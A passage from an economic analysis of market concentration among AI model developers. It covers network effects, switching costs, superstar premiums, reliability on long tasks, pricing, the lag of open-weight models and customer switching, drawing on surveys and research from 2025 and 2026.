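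The buyers in Arthur's model do not look ahead, and in the basic version nobody owns the technologies. An owner of B could have paid a few early buyers to choose it. Economists also disagree about how often markets lock in to a worse product. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a better alternative was weak.

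### What keeps a market from tipping

With small changes to this example, both products survive. One such change is multihoming, where a buyer uses several competing suppliers at once, so A can gain a user without B losing one. Making the products compatible works even better, because every user then adds to the value of both and A's lead in users gives it no advantage.

Varied tastes slow tipping. If each buyer's preferred product were worth 30 more than the other, instead of 3, the market would tip only at a lead of 31, which takes 961 arrivals on average. Network effects may also level off. If users beyond the third added nothing to A's value, its lead could never outweigh a preference of 3, and buyers who preferred B would keep buying it.

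Buyer 9 would still choose A if she could switch every day, because A is worth more to her while the others use it. Low switching costs therefore matter less here than when buyers stay with a product because of their own past investment, such as the time they spent learning it.

### Multihoming among AI customers

Large companies use several AI models. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, published a survey of 100 chief information officers at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that 81 percent of the companies used three or more model families, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier.

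This is good evidence against a single seller taking all large customers, although OpenAI still received about 56 percent of the surveyed companies' spending on models. The companies also tended to use different models for different work, with OpenAI ahead in chatbots and Anthropic in software development, so a company may use three models overall but only one for each task. The result is consistent with Sutton's exception for varied tastes, but each kind of work might still end up with its own dominant seller.

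Spending is concentrated, though surveys disagree about who leads. Observer cites a later estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that gives Anthropic 55 percent of what companies spend on models through APIs, the connections that software uses to call a model, and gives Anthropic and OpenAI together 86 percent. Both surveys come from investors, and each ranks a company the investor has backed first. They cover different dates and kinds of spending, so both could be right, but neither source is neutral. Under Sutton's argument, we would also expect a market with two large sellers, even without network effects.

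Individual users may be less likely to use several providers at once. Korinek and Vipra note that flat subscription fees discourage people from signing up with more than one. Business customers who pay by usage don't face this disincentive, and usage-based sales made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

### Possible network effects in AI

Korinek and Vipra compare AI models with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where one or a few companies survived years of losses and then earned monopoly profits. They find similar economies of scale but much weaker network effects, since a ChatGPT user gains little directly when someone else joins. They consider user inertia a serious obstacle to competitors. Learning from user data could also help the leader, though they do not consider it the main source of improvement. The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel and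 the computer scientist Alex Pentland took a similar view in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models* (2023). They saw vigorous competition and wanted legal institutions to keep a handful of firms from ending it.

Developer tools are the most plausible source of an indirect network effect. If more people build on one model, it should gain more add-ons and more programmers who know how to use it, which makes it more useful to new customers. Korinek and Vipra report that users created over 100,000 customized versions of ChatGPT after OpenAI introduced them in November 2023, and suggest that this may be a first step toward a platform. But we can't tell from the number of add-ons whether they keep customers from switching to another model.

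Vercel, a developer platform that routes requests to many models, provides better evidence of switching. AFP reports that open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, processed 13 percent of the text on Vercel in April 2026 and more than half in August. This suggests that switching is easy for customers who connect through such a service. These customers may switch more readily than most, though, and Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel.

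Shared protocols also have network effects, but these don't necessarily favor one developer. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it the following year. A tool built to this standard can work with either company's models, so each new tool adds value to both. Katz and Shapiro call this compatibility, and in their model the company with the larger user base has more reason to refuse it. OpenAI had the larger user base, so its decision to adopt the protocol suggests that it saw little to gain from a closed network of tools.

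Stored memory and personalization create switching costs. An assistant that remembers a user's projects is more useful to that user but not to anyone else, so this is not strictly a network effect. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), Jan Karstens, the chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, says that documents, slides and projects now sit inside AI tools. He expects moving them to become a real problem within one to two years. A poll of 500 American executives by Zapier, which sells automation software, found that 46 percent worried about data migration and relying too much on one vendor. Neither source measures how many customers stayed because of stored data.

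Karstens also describes a natural test from the summer of 2026, when Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models and had to switch them off for everyone. He says teams that had planned for losing any vendor barely noticed, while the others had to scramble. If he is right, switching costs depend heavily on how a customer has built its systems.

Default placement is better supported by evidence. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 65 percent of companies preferred established vendors, citing trust, easier purchasing and integration with existing systems. More than 90 percent had paid licenses for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. This advantage comes from distribution rather than a network effect, and it belongs to the application's seller. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft's AI products ran on OpenAI's models, so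 Microsoft had the default position without having the leading model.

Korinek and Vipra also describe a mechanism that does depend on a quality gap. A developer with better models can use them to speed up its own research, which may widen its lead until nobody can catch up. They call this an intelligence feedback loop and note that it would work only if further progress does not become too difficult too quickly. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic has made this loop the core of its business plan and expects to lose to its rivals without it. The prospectus is evidence of what Anthropic believes, but AFP observes that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has so far stayed on top for long.

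### When suppliers are also rivals

Vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production, can also concentrate a market. Korinek and Vipra worry that a cloud company with its own AI models could deny rival developers the compute they need, or keep them out of the software that customers already use. Google, for example, makes chips and rents them out, and it also trains the Gemini models and builds them into its office software. Integration can also benefit buyers, because it removes the profit margin that each separate company would add and makes firms more willing to invest in equipment that suits only one partner.

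Anthropic depends on such companies, including Google and Amazon, which own shares in it, supply much of its compute and resell its models. ITPro reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came through cloud providers. Google could therefore hurt Anthropic, a competitor, by withholding chips or favoring Gemini in its cloud store. But Google would also lose a great deal of money, since Anthropic owes it at least $121.3 billion for capacity through July 2033. As long as that contract holds, Google profits from Anthropic's growth even when Claude takes customers from Gemini.

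## Whether the best AI model earns a superstar's premium

A developer with most of a market earns a superstar's premium only if buyers are paying for its better model. Rosen's two conditions suggest checking whether buyers refuse to accept more output from a worse model as a substitute for a better one, and whether the best model can serve many buyers cheaply.

Repeated attempts by a worse model can sometimes replace a better one. If a cheap model solves a programming problem on half of its attempts, and an automatic test can recognize a correct answer, four independent attempts have a 94 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer. A better model is then worth little more than the price of the extra attempts. The method fails on long tasks if nobody can check the work along the way, because an early mistake spoils everything that follows.

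### Reliability on long tasks

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the task. It then finishes a task of *H* steps with probability *p*^*H*. Setting this equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

*H* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*)

This length is 69 steps at *p* = 0.99, 138 at 0.995 and 693 at 0.999. Raising accuracy by half a percentage point doubles the length at 0.99 but adds almost nothing at 0.50. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy can be worth a great deal. Employers usually pay people for their time, so a model's economic value may depend on how long a task it can complete.

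A buyer with a particular job, however, cares about the chance of finishing it. The table shows how that chance changes for a 100-step job as the error rate halves.

| Errors per 100 steps | Length completed half the time | Chance of finishing a 100-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 | 2% |
| 2 | 34 | 13% |
| 1 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 138 | 61% |
| 0.25 | 277 | 78% |
| 0.125 | 554 | 88% |

Each halving of the error rate doubles the length in the middle column, but the value of a halving to this buyer peaks and then declines. Going from 1 error to 0.5 adds 24 percentage points to the chance of success, while going from 0.25 to 0.125 adds only 10. On a ten-step job, going from 1 error to 0.5 raises the chance of success from 90 to 95 percent. The seller of the best model can therefore charge a large premium to buyers whose jobs are near the limit of what models can do, but not to buyers with short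 jobs.

### A test with running totals

The formula assumes that a model's accuracy stays the same throughout the task, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested how far real models depart from these assumptions. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so it tested only whether a model could keep carrying out simple instructions.

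The first experiment used two families of open-weight models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

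Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models were reacting to their own mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into a model's record of earlier turns, it made more errors at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not, even when the record was full of wrong answers. The formula may therefore overestimate the performance of models that answer directly and be more accurate for reasoning models.

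In a second experiment, Sinha and colleagues measured how many words each model could add up in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, xAI's Grok 4 managed 384 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5 got 99.990 percent of steps right and Claude Sonnet 4 got 99.948 percent, so a gap of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in the number of words.

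The paper also has direct evidence of imperfect substitution. Running a model several times and taking the most common answer improved the results only slightly, and did not reproduce the gains from a larger model. But a calculator would do this task perfectly, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on real long tasks. In real work, agents can undo many mistakes. If an agent with 99 percent accuracy catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, it performs like one with 99.9 percent accuracy. A cheap model with good tests can therefore replace a better model on some long tasks.

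### When one bad part spoils the product

Economists described human work in a similar way long before language models existed. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) modeled production as a series of tasks in which any mistake can reduce the value of the whole product. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. According to the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory*, the model assumes that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker, which is Rosen's condition of imperfect substitution.

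The qualities of the tasks multiply. Suppose a product with five tasks would be worth $1 million if every task were done perfectly. If each task has quality 0.9, the product is worth about $590,000. Raising one task's quality to 0.99 adds $59,000. If the other four are already at 0.99, the same improvement adds $86,000. A firm with better workers will therefore pay more for another good one, so the best workers end up together and wages rise steeply with skill.

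An AI model can take the place of one of these workers. Firms have to bid against each other for a good engineer, who can work at only one of them, but a developer can sell the same model to all of them. If the developer charges everyone the same price per unit of text, it cannot collect the full $86,000 from the better firm without losing the other as a customer. O-ring production can thus make a model very valuable to some customers without giving its developer a matching income.

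The same multiplication means that an unreliable model lowers the value of the whole product. If four tasks have quality 0.99 and the model does the fifth at 0.5, the product loses about half of its value. The model is then a poor bargain even at a very low price.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this kind of production to machines. In the model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so automating one task leaves more time for the others. Suppose a worker splits a day equally between two tasks and achieves quality 0.5 on each, for an output of 0.25. If a machine does one task at quality 0.4 and the worker's full attention raises the other to 1, output rises to 0.4, even though the machine is worse at its task than the worker was. So an AI model does not have to be the best, or even as good as a person, to be worth using.

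Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may adopt automation in bundles, even if the machines improve smoothly. Some improvements then bring a developer no new business and others bring a lot, so the developer's returns are closer to a step function than to a convex curve. Workers can also get part of the gain, because better automation makes the remaining manual tasks more valuable.

### Revenue from new models

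More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models under six months old, which suggests that its customers move quickly to new models. Anthropic also says each new version of Claude has increased sales, according to AFP's report on TechCentral.ie.

This could happen even if customers cared little about the improvement. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that developers often release a new version at about the same price as the old one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had nearly identical prices. A customer who can upgrade at no extra charge should do so even for a tiny gain. New Sonnet models also took most of their usage from older Sonnet models rather than from rivals, so part of the 80 percent is probably money that existing customers would have spent on Claude anyway.

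Existing customers are also spending far more in total. The Indian Express (2026) reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, after subtracting those who left or cut back. Better models may have given these customers new uses for AI. The customers may also have been at an early stage of adopting it, and data on revenue by model age cannot distinguish between these explanations.

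New models also dominate the cheap end of the market. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that models added to its platform within the previous six months handled 81 percent of all text there in July 2026. The most heavily used model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about a sixteenth of the platform's average price. A large revenue share for new models is therefore weak evidence that the best model earns a premium.

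### Text and spending on Vercel

Vercel's comparison of text with spending is more useful. In AFP's figures for August 2026, open-weight models accounted for most of the text, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. In Vercel's own figures for July, Anthropic received 65 percent of the spending for 30 percent of the tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge for, so its average token cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's. It received more than 80 percent of the spending on coding. Vercel's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so it is hard to attribute these payments to lock-in.

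But the figure of 4.4 compares Anthropic's models with a mixture that includes some very cheap ones. Anthropic's least expensive model costs about two-thirds of the platform's average, while OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano costs a sixth. Prices are closer among leading models. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) gives a July list price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Vercel's data are good evidence that customers pay much more for frontier models than for cheap ones, but they do not show that the best frontier model earns much more per token than the second best, as a superstar effect would require.

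Vercel's measurements have other problems besides the doubt about whether its customers are typical. In June, open-weight models handled 29 percent of the text, but only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). A minority of customers can therefore change the text figures substantially. Vercel also values spending at list prices, which leaves out any discounts for large customers.

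Spending is price times volume, and neither measures the value of a finished job. PitchBook, which sells data to investors, argues that a model's failure rate affects the cost of a task more than its price per token does. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20 percent of the time, while a better one costs $4 and succeeds 95 percent of the time. If checking each attempt costs $2, a success costs an average of $15 with the cheap model and about $6.30 with the better one. The better model's developer could therefore raise its price to about $12 per attempt before the cheap model became the less expensive choice.

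Prices among open-weight models also suggest that quality earns a premium. Two newer models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek. They still accounted for the whole increase in open-weight spending in July, when open-weight models' share of total spending more than doubled to 8.6 percent. DeepSeek's volume grew greatly that month, but its share of spending barely moved.

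### Price and measured capability

Demirer and colleagues come closest to measuring how price varies with capability. They combined prices and usage on OpenRouter, another service that routes requests, with data from Microsoft's cloud and an index of benchmark scores. At any given time, the most expensive tenth of models cost 50 to 150 times as much as the cheapest tenth. Capability explains only part of this gap, since open models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones with the same score. Yet open models handled less than 30 percent of the text on OpenRouter in 2025, so customers were apparently paying for something the index didn't measure.

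Demand for capability also varied by use. Programmers chose models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play mostly used much weaker ones. In *Model Release Exhaustion*, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) found a similar pattern in August 2026, when 84 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models below the state of the art. The six most popular of these offered about 77 percent of frontier performance at 2.5 percent of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so a customer who wanted full frontier performance had to pay 40 times as much.

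This price curve looks extremely convex, but the benchmark scale makes it hard to interpret. Demirer and colleagues warn that going from 20 to 21 on the index may not be the same improvement as going from 60 to 61. If points near the top represent larger improvements, a price that rose linearly with actual improvement would look convex against the index. The choice of scale matters for reliability too, because the length of task a model can complete rises at an increasing rate with its accuracy but is almost exactly proportional to one divided by its error rate. List prices also show only what sellers ask, so we can't draw conclusions about income without knowing how much people buy at those prices.

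### The cost of serving another customer

Frontier models only partly meet Rosen's second condition. Another copy of a singer's recording costs almost nothing, but a model needs computing power for every answer. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That was 55 percent of its revenue, down from 201 percent a year earlier. The spending includes training; serving customers took only about 15 percent of revenue.

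A better model often costs more to serve, whereas a star's recording costs no more to copy than anyone else's. The computing needed for each token rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. If a developer improves a model by making it larger, part of the higher price only covers the higher cost of serving it.

Capacity is a tighter limit. Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve, and its prospectus lists the inability to secure enough computing power among its major risks (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). When every chip is in use, serving a new customer means turning away another, so the true cost of the sale is the revenue the other customer would have brought in.

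A shortage can protect the runner-up as well. In Borghans and Groot's example, the weaker artist earned money only while neither artist could make free copies. Shortages may similarly let several AI developers charge high prices at once. If so, part of the current premium for frontier models pays for scarce chips and will shrink as new data centers open.

The third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of what happens when a developer's relative quality declines. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent, after growing by 145 percent in the previous quarter. thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when its models were weaker relative to those of OpenAI and others, though he also mentions concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. If he is right, quality matters a great deal to sales. But Anthropic's revenue still grew, whereas in Adler's account a star who loses the lead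 also loses the income. One likely reason is the shortage of capacity, because customers could not all move to a better model at once.

### How much quality is worth buying

In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) ask how much a developer should spend on training to maximize profit. They assume that each buyer has a minimum quality and pays nothing for a model below it. The amount each buyer will pay therefore jumps from zero at that minimum, but the developer's sales rise gradually as a better model meets more buyers' minimums.

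The result depends on how the thresholds are spread out. Hao and Merrill assume that the number of buyers with a threshold near *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^(1+*γ*), so a higher *γ* means fewer demanding buyers. For a model of quality *q*, the highest price per token is proportional to:

*f*(*q*) = (1 − *q*^(−*γ*))/*γ*

At *γ* = −1 the thresholds are evenly spread and this price rises linearly with quality. At *γ* = 0 the formula becomes ln(*q*), so each further improvement in quality adds less to the price.

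The developer can sell more tokens only by lowering the price. A better model lets it both charge more and sell more, so its profit before training costs rises with the square of its margin, as the singer's income did in Rosen's model. The table leaves out the cost of serving customers and sets the remaining constants so that this profit equals *f*(*q*)².

| Quality | Evenly spread thresholds (*γ* = −1) | Fewer demanding buyers (*γ* = 0) | Very few demanding buyers (*γ* = 1) |
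|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 9.00 | 1.92 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 25.00 | 3.21 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 49.00 | 4.32 | 0.77 |

Returns to quality are convex in the first column. In the other two, each increase of 2 adds less than the one before.

Improving quality is also expensive. By typical estimates of how models improve with size, doubling quality takes about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data, and therefore a hundred times as much computing. Even in the first column, using a hundred times as much training computing to raise quality from 4 to 8 multiplies profit, before training costs, by only about five. A developer can therefore face convex returns to quality but strongly diminishing returns to spending.

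Hao and Merrill compare their model with Epoch AI's estimate that the computing used to train frontier models grew fivefold a year. In the model, profit-maximizing training costs can grow at most 7.6-fold a year when *γ* is −1, and 4.1-fold when it is 0. They put the break-even value of *γ* at about −0.77 and conclude that current growth makes sense only if the price buyers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality.

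This comparison appears to mix two units, because Hao and Merrill's limits are for training costs in dollars, while the fivefold figure is for the amount of computing. They estimate that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing each year, so spending grew only about 3.6-fold. That is below the limit even when *γ* is 0. Current spending could therefore be reasonable even if demand for quality is much weaker than they suggest. If developers are running out of training data, however, the model implies that they should spend less on training as hardware improves.

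The theory assumes that demand doesn't rise faster than quality, so it can't be used to test whether it does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has claimed that the social and economic value of steadily increasing intelligence grows super-exponentially. Hao and Merrill note that he has an interest in saying so and that the claim isn't well defined. Their own assumption is conventional in economics, but they accept that someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative might reject it.

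They also assume that the developer is a monopolist, which matters more. If a monopolist raises quality from 6 to 8, it can charge for the full value of quality 8, because a buyer's only alternative is to use no model. If a rival already offers quality 7 at a low price, the developer can charge only for the difference between 7 and 8, and only until the rival catches up.

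## Price cuts, open models and short leads

Suppose every buyer values one AI model at $10 per task and a rival model at $9, and each costs $1 per task to serve. The rival can cut its price to $1 without losing money, so the leader can charge just under $2. The leader wins every buyer but earns only about $1 per task, which is the gap in quality, as in Borghans and Groot's example of the two artists. If the rival improves until buyers value it at $9.90, the leader still wins every buyer, but its profit drops to about 10 cents per task.

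A company can therefore take the whole market without earning a large payoff. In this example, the leader earns nothing until its model is better than the rival's, and then earns an extra $1 per task for each extra $1 of quality. The payoff is convex overall because it starts rising at the rival's quality, but above that point each equal improvement adds the same amount.

The cost of serving a model matters as much as its quality. If the better model cost $2 per task to serve and the rival's still cost $1, the leader would make no profit, because $2 is the most it could charge. A rival can therefore cancel out a lead in quality if its model is cheap enough to run.

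### Buyers with different needs

Differences among buyers can make a lead much more profitable. Suppose several companies host an open-weight model and sell it at its cost of $1 per task, while one developer sells a better closed model, which customers can use only on the developer's terms. Of 100 buyers with one task each, 20 have a hard task, for which the closed model is worth $10 and the open one $4. For the other 80, the closed model is worth $5 and the open one $4.90.

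If the closed model also costs $1 to serve, its developer has to charge just under $1.10 to win all 100 buyers, and makes a profit of about $10. If it charges just under $7, it keeps only the 20 buyers with hard tasks but makes about $120, twelve times as much. That profit still depends on the open model's quality. If the open model's value on hard tasks rises from $4 to $7, the most the developer can charge these buyers drops to $4, and its profit drops to $60.

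In an economic model described in Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, users who gain little from AI switch to a cheap open-weight model, while those who gain a lot stay with the premium one. The premium developer does best by cutting its mid-range prices, so that the users in between do not leave or split their work among several providers.

Buyers may also disagree about which model is better. If half of them value model A at $10 and model B at $9, and the other half value them the other way round, each developer can charge its own half almost $1 more than its rival's price, even if the rival sells at cost. Economists call this horizontal differentiation. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) considers it particularly important for AI, because no developer can expect to have the most capable model all the time. A developer that falls behind can still charge more than its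 costs if some buyers prefer its model.

### Price cuts and price increases

The price of any given level of capability has fallen quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model with GPT-4's benchmark performance fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Other estimates show slower declines. The Toulouse School of Economics estimates that the price of the same class of model fell by around 90 percent in its first 16 months. Morningstar, an investment research company, estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, according to an AFP report on TechCentral.ie. Together, these estimates imply that prices fell by a factor of about 6 to 30 a year. Demirer and colleagues track the lowest price on offer, so a single very cheap model can change their figure.

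These figures are weak evidence about profits at the frontier. Prices for an old level of capability fall when hardware and methods improve, as well as when competition gets tougher. Customers also kept moving to better models, so the average price they paid for input text on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million tokens throughout 2025. Developers of closed models rarely cut the price of an existing model that year. Weighted by usage, 0.9 percent of closed-model prices changed in a typical week, compared with 10.5 percent of open-weight prices.

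The leading developers openly cut prices in the summer of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. It soon cut Luna's price by 80 percent and Terra's by 20 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*. AFP dates a fivefold cut, probably Luna's, to July. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September and promoted its new Claude 5.5 models as cheaper and more efficient. In late October, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, still cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

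OpenAI's cuts roughly match what the Toulouse model predicts, since they applied to Terra and Luna but not to Sol, which competes directly with the best Claude models. A few months earlier, prices for the best models had been rising. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reports that OpenAI raised prices by up to 92 percent with GPT-5.5 and that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost significantly more than its predecessor. Some of these increases may have covered higher serving costs, but a developer could not have passed those costs on if its customers regarded cheaper models as equivalent.

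### How long a lead lasts

A developer can charge for a lead only while it has one. Suppose customers pay 10 cents more per task for an improvement and run a billion tasks a month, so the improvement brings in $100 million a month. If a rival matches it after four months, the improvement has earned $400 million. A developer that spent $500 million on it has lost money, even though it had the best model for those four months.

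The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lead on this index changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026. The following table lists the models that set a new high on the index during part of that period.

| Release date | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
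| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| February 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

Google took the lead twice, for 23 days and then for 14. But the margins are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 Pro is 155.8 to 167.5, which includes the scores of the three models before it. Some of these changes of lead may therefore be noise. The index could not reliably separate the leading developers, which is a problem for any developer hoping to charge more for ranking first.

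Open-weight models are further behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best of them had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. The two averages cover different periods, but these estimates show no sign that the gap is closing.

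Open-weight models may be further behind than public benchmarks suggest. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's index, the lag would be closer to eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on the organization's own test of reasoning about furniture assembly. However, private testers often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and the LessWrong post warns that poor hosting can make the models look worse than they are.

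### A crowded leaderboard

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies whether competition makes models equally good, alike, or both. In its theory, each developer divides its investment among several skills to win as many comparisons with rival models as possible. If returns to investment diminish, a developer that is behind in a skill can improve it more easily than the leader, so the gaps tend to shrink. But if developers differ in which skills they can improve most cheaply, their models can remain different.

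The data used to test these ideas come from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes are used to calculate Elo ratings like those in chess, and a model with a 100-point lead usually wins about 64 percent of comparisons. The data cover 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026.

From July 2024, the leader's gap over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, over the 20th by 61 percent, and over the 50th by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold, which suggests that the gaps did not shrink only because one company released many similar models. Developers improved most in the categories where they were weakest. For every 10 points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next models gained an average of 4.8 additional points there.

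Some developers had lasting strengths and weaknesses. Raman and colleagues compared each developer's performance in a category with what its overall strength would predict. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer did better than predicted in every quarter or worse in every quarter. For example, Cohere's models were always relatively strong in creative writing, and Anthropic's were always relatively weak in the English category. These differences grew at first but later shrank.

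Usage on OpenRouter also became less concentrated among developers. Raman and colleagues measured this with the effective number of developers, which is one divided by the sum of squared market shares. Four developers with equal shares count as 4, but if one has 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, the effective number is only 1.9. The effective number on OpenRouter rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

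This is good evidence against a single model pulling away from the rest in general use. It is weaker evidence that the remaining differences are unimportant, because a voter comparing two short answers may not notice a difference in reliability that matters on a long programming task. Raman and colleagues say that their results do not prove that leaderboards caused the convergence, and that some OpenRouter traffic comes from software that picks the model automatically.

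### Customers who switch

OpenRouter analyzed about 120,000 companies that use Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Anthropic's share of these companies' spending on the two developers fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half by September.

Several founders and analysts attributed the change to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI designed to be cost-efficient. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, estimated that he spends about 20 percent less using OpenAI's models than he would with Anthropic's. He also objected to Anthropic's decision to store data from users of Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, because Retool had promised its customers that all data would be deleted. David Zhu of Reevo, which makes sales software, switched partly to save money and partly to avoid depending on one developer. So a developer can lose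 a large share of customers' spending to a rival whose advantage is mostly price or contract terms.

A developer's income can also rise while its share falls. If these companies' total spending on the two developers doubled while Anthropic's share fell from three-quarters to half, Anthropic's sales to them still grew by a third. The companies are not typical, since many are AI startups.

Data from Ramp, a company that handles business payments, show smaller swings. In April 2026, 34.4 percent of the companies in its index paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had been ahead. These figures count customers regardless of how much each one spends. Anthropic had led in spending since the start of the year, until OpenAI overtook it in mid-September. By the end of that week, Anthropic was narrowly ahead again. Ramp's customers are mostly American and lean toward fast-growing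 technology companies.

In one dataset, one developer lost about a quarter of the two firms' combined sales over roughly nine months, while in the other the two firms stayed close together. If all buyers were alike, each change of lead would have moved the entire market. These results are what we would expect if many customers are willing to switch but disagree about which model is best for them.

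### Customers who stay

Other customers stay with expensive models that seem no better. Fradkin studied OpenRouter usage around three launches in early 2025 and found that customers took up new models within weeks. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost $3 per million input tokens compared with Gemini's $1.25 and scored 60 percent on a programming benchmark where Gemini scored 73. The comparison covers only Gemini's first weeks, when Google limited use of the free trial version. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, or may have worked better with popular programming tools.

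Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models processed about 80 percent of the text on OpenRouter and received over 95 percent of the revenue, at an average price six times that of open-weight models. Many customers were using a closed model when an open-weight one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue calculated that switching in all such cases would cut average prices by more than 70 percent, and extrapolated this to a saving of $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025.

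That number is very uncertain, because OpenRouter handles less than 1 percent of the market and the estimate relies on benchmarks to judge which model is better. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may care about other things, such as trust in the developer, switching costs, or avoiding foreign models. If a closed model's extra reliability is worth its price, a customer who switched would save money but get a less reliable model. Their evidence is therefore consistent with either inertia or differences in quality. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, favors the quality explanation. It concludes that models are not yet a commodity, since many users pay extra for capability or stability, while some nearly free models get little use because they are not reliable enough.

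Companies hosting the same model compete on more than price. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same open-weight model and found that a host with a 10 percent lower price handled about 11 percent more text. In the example at the start of this section, any price cut between identical models would have won every buyer, but actual hosts differ in speed and reliability and have limited capacity. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some customers, so the estimate partly measures how that software responds to prices.

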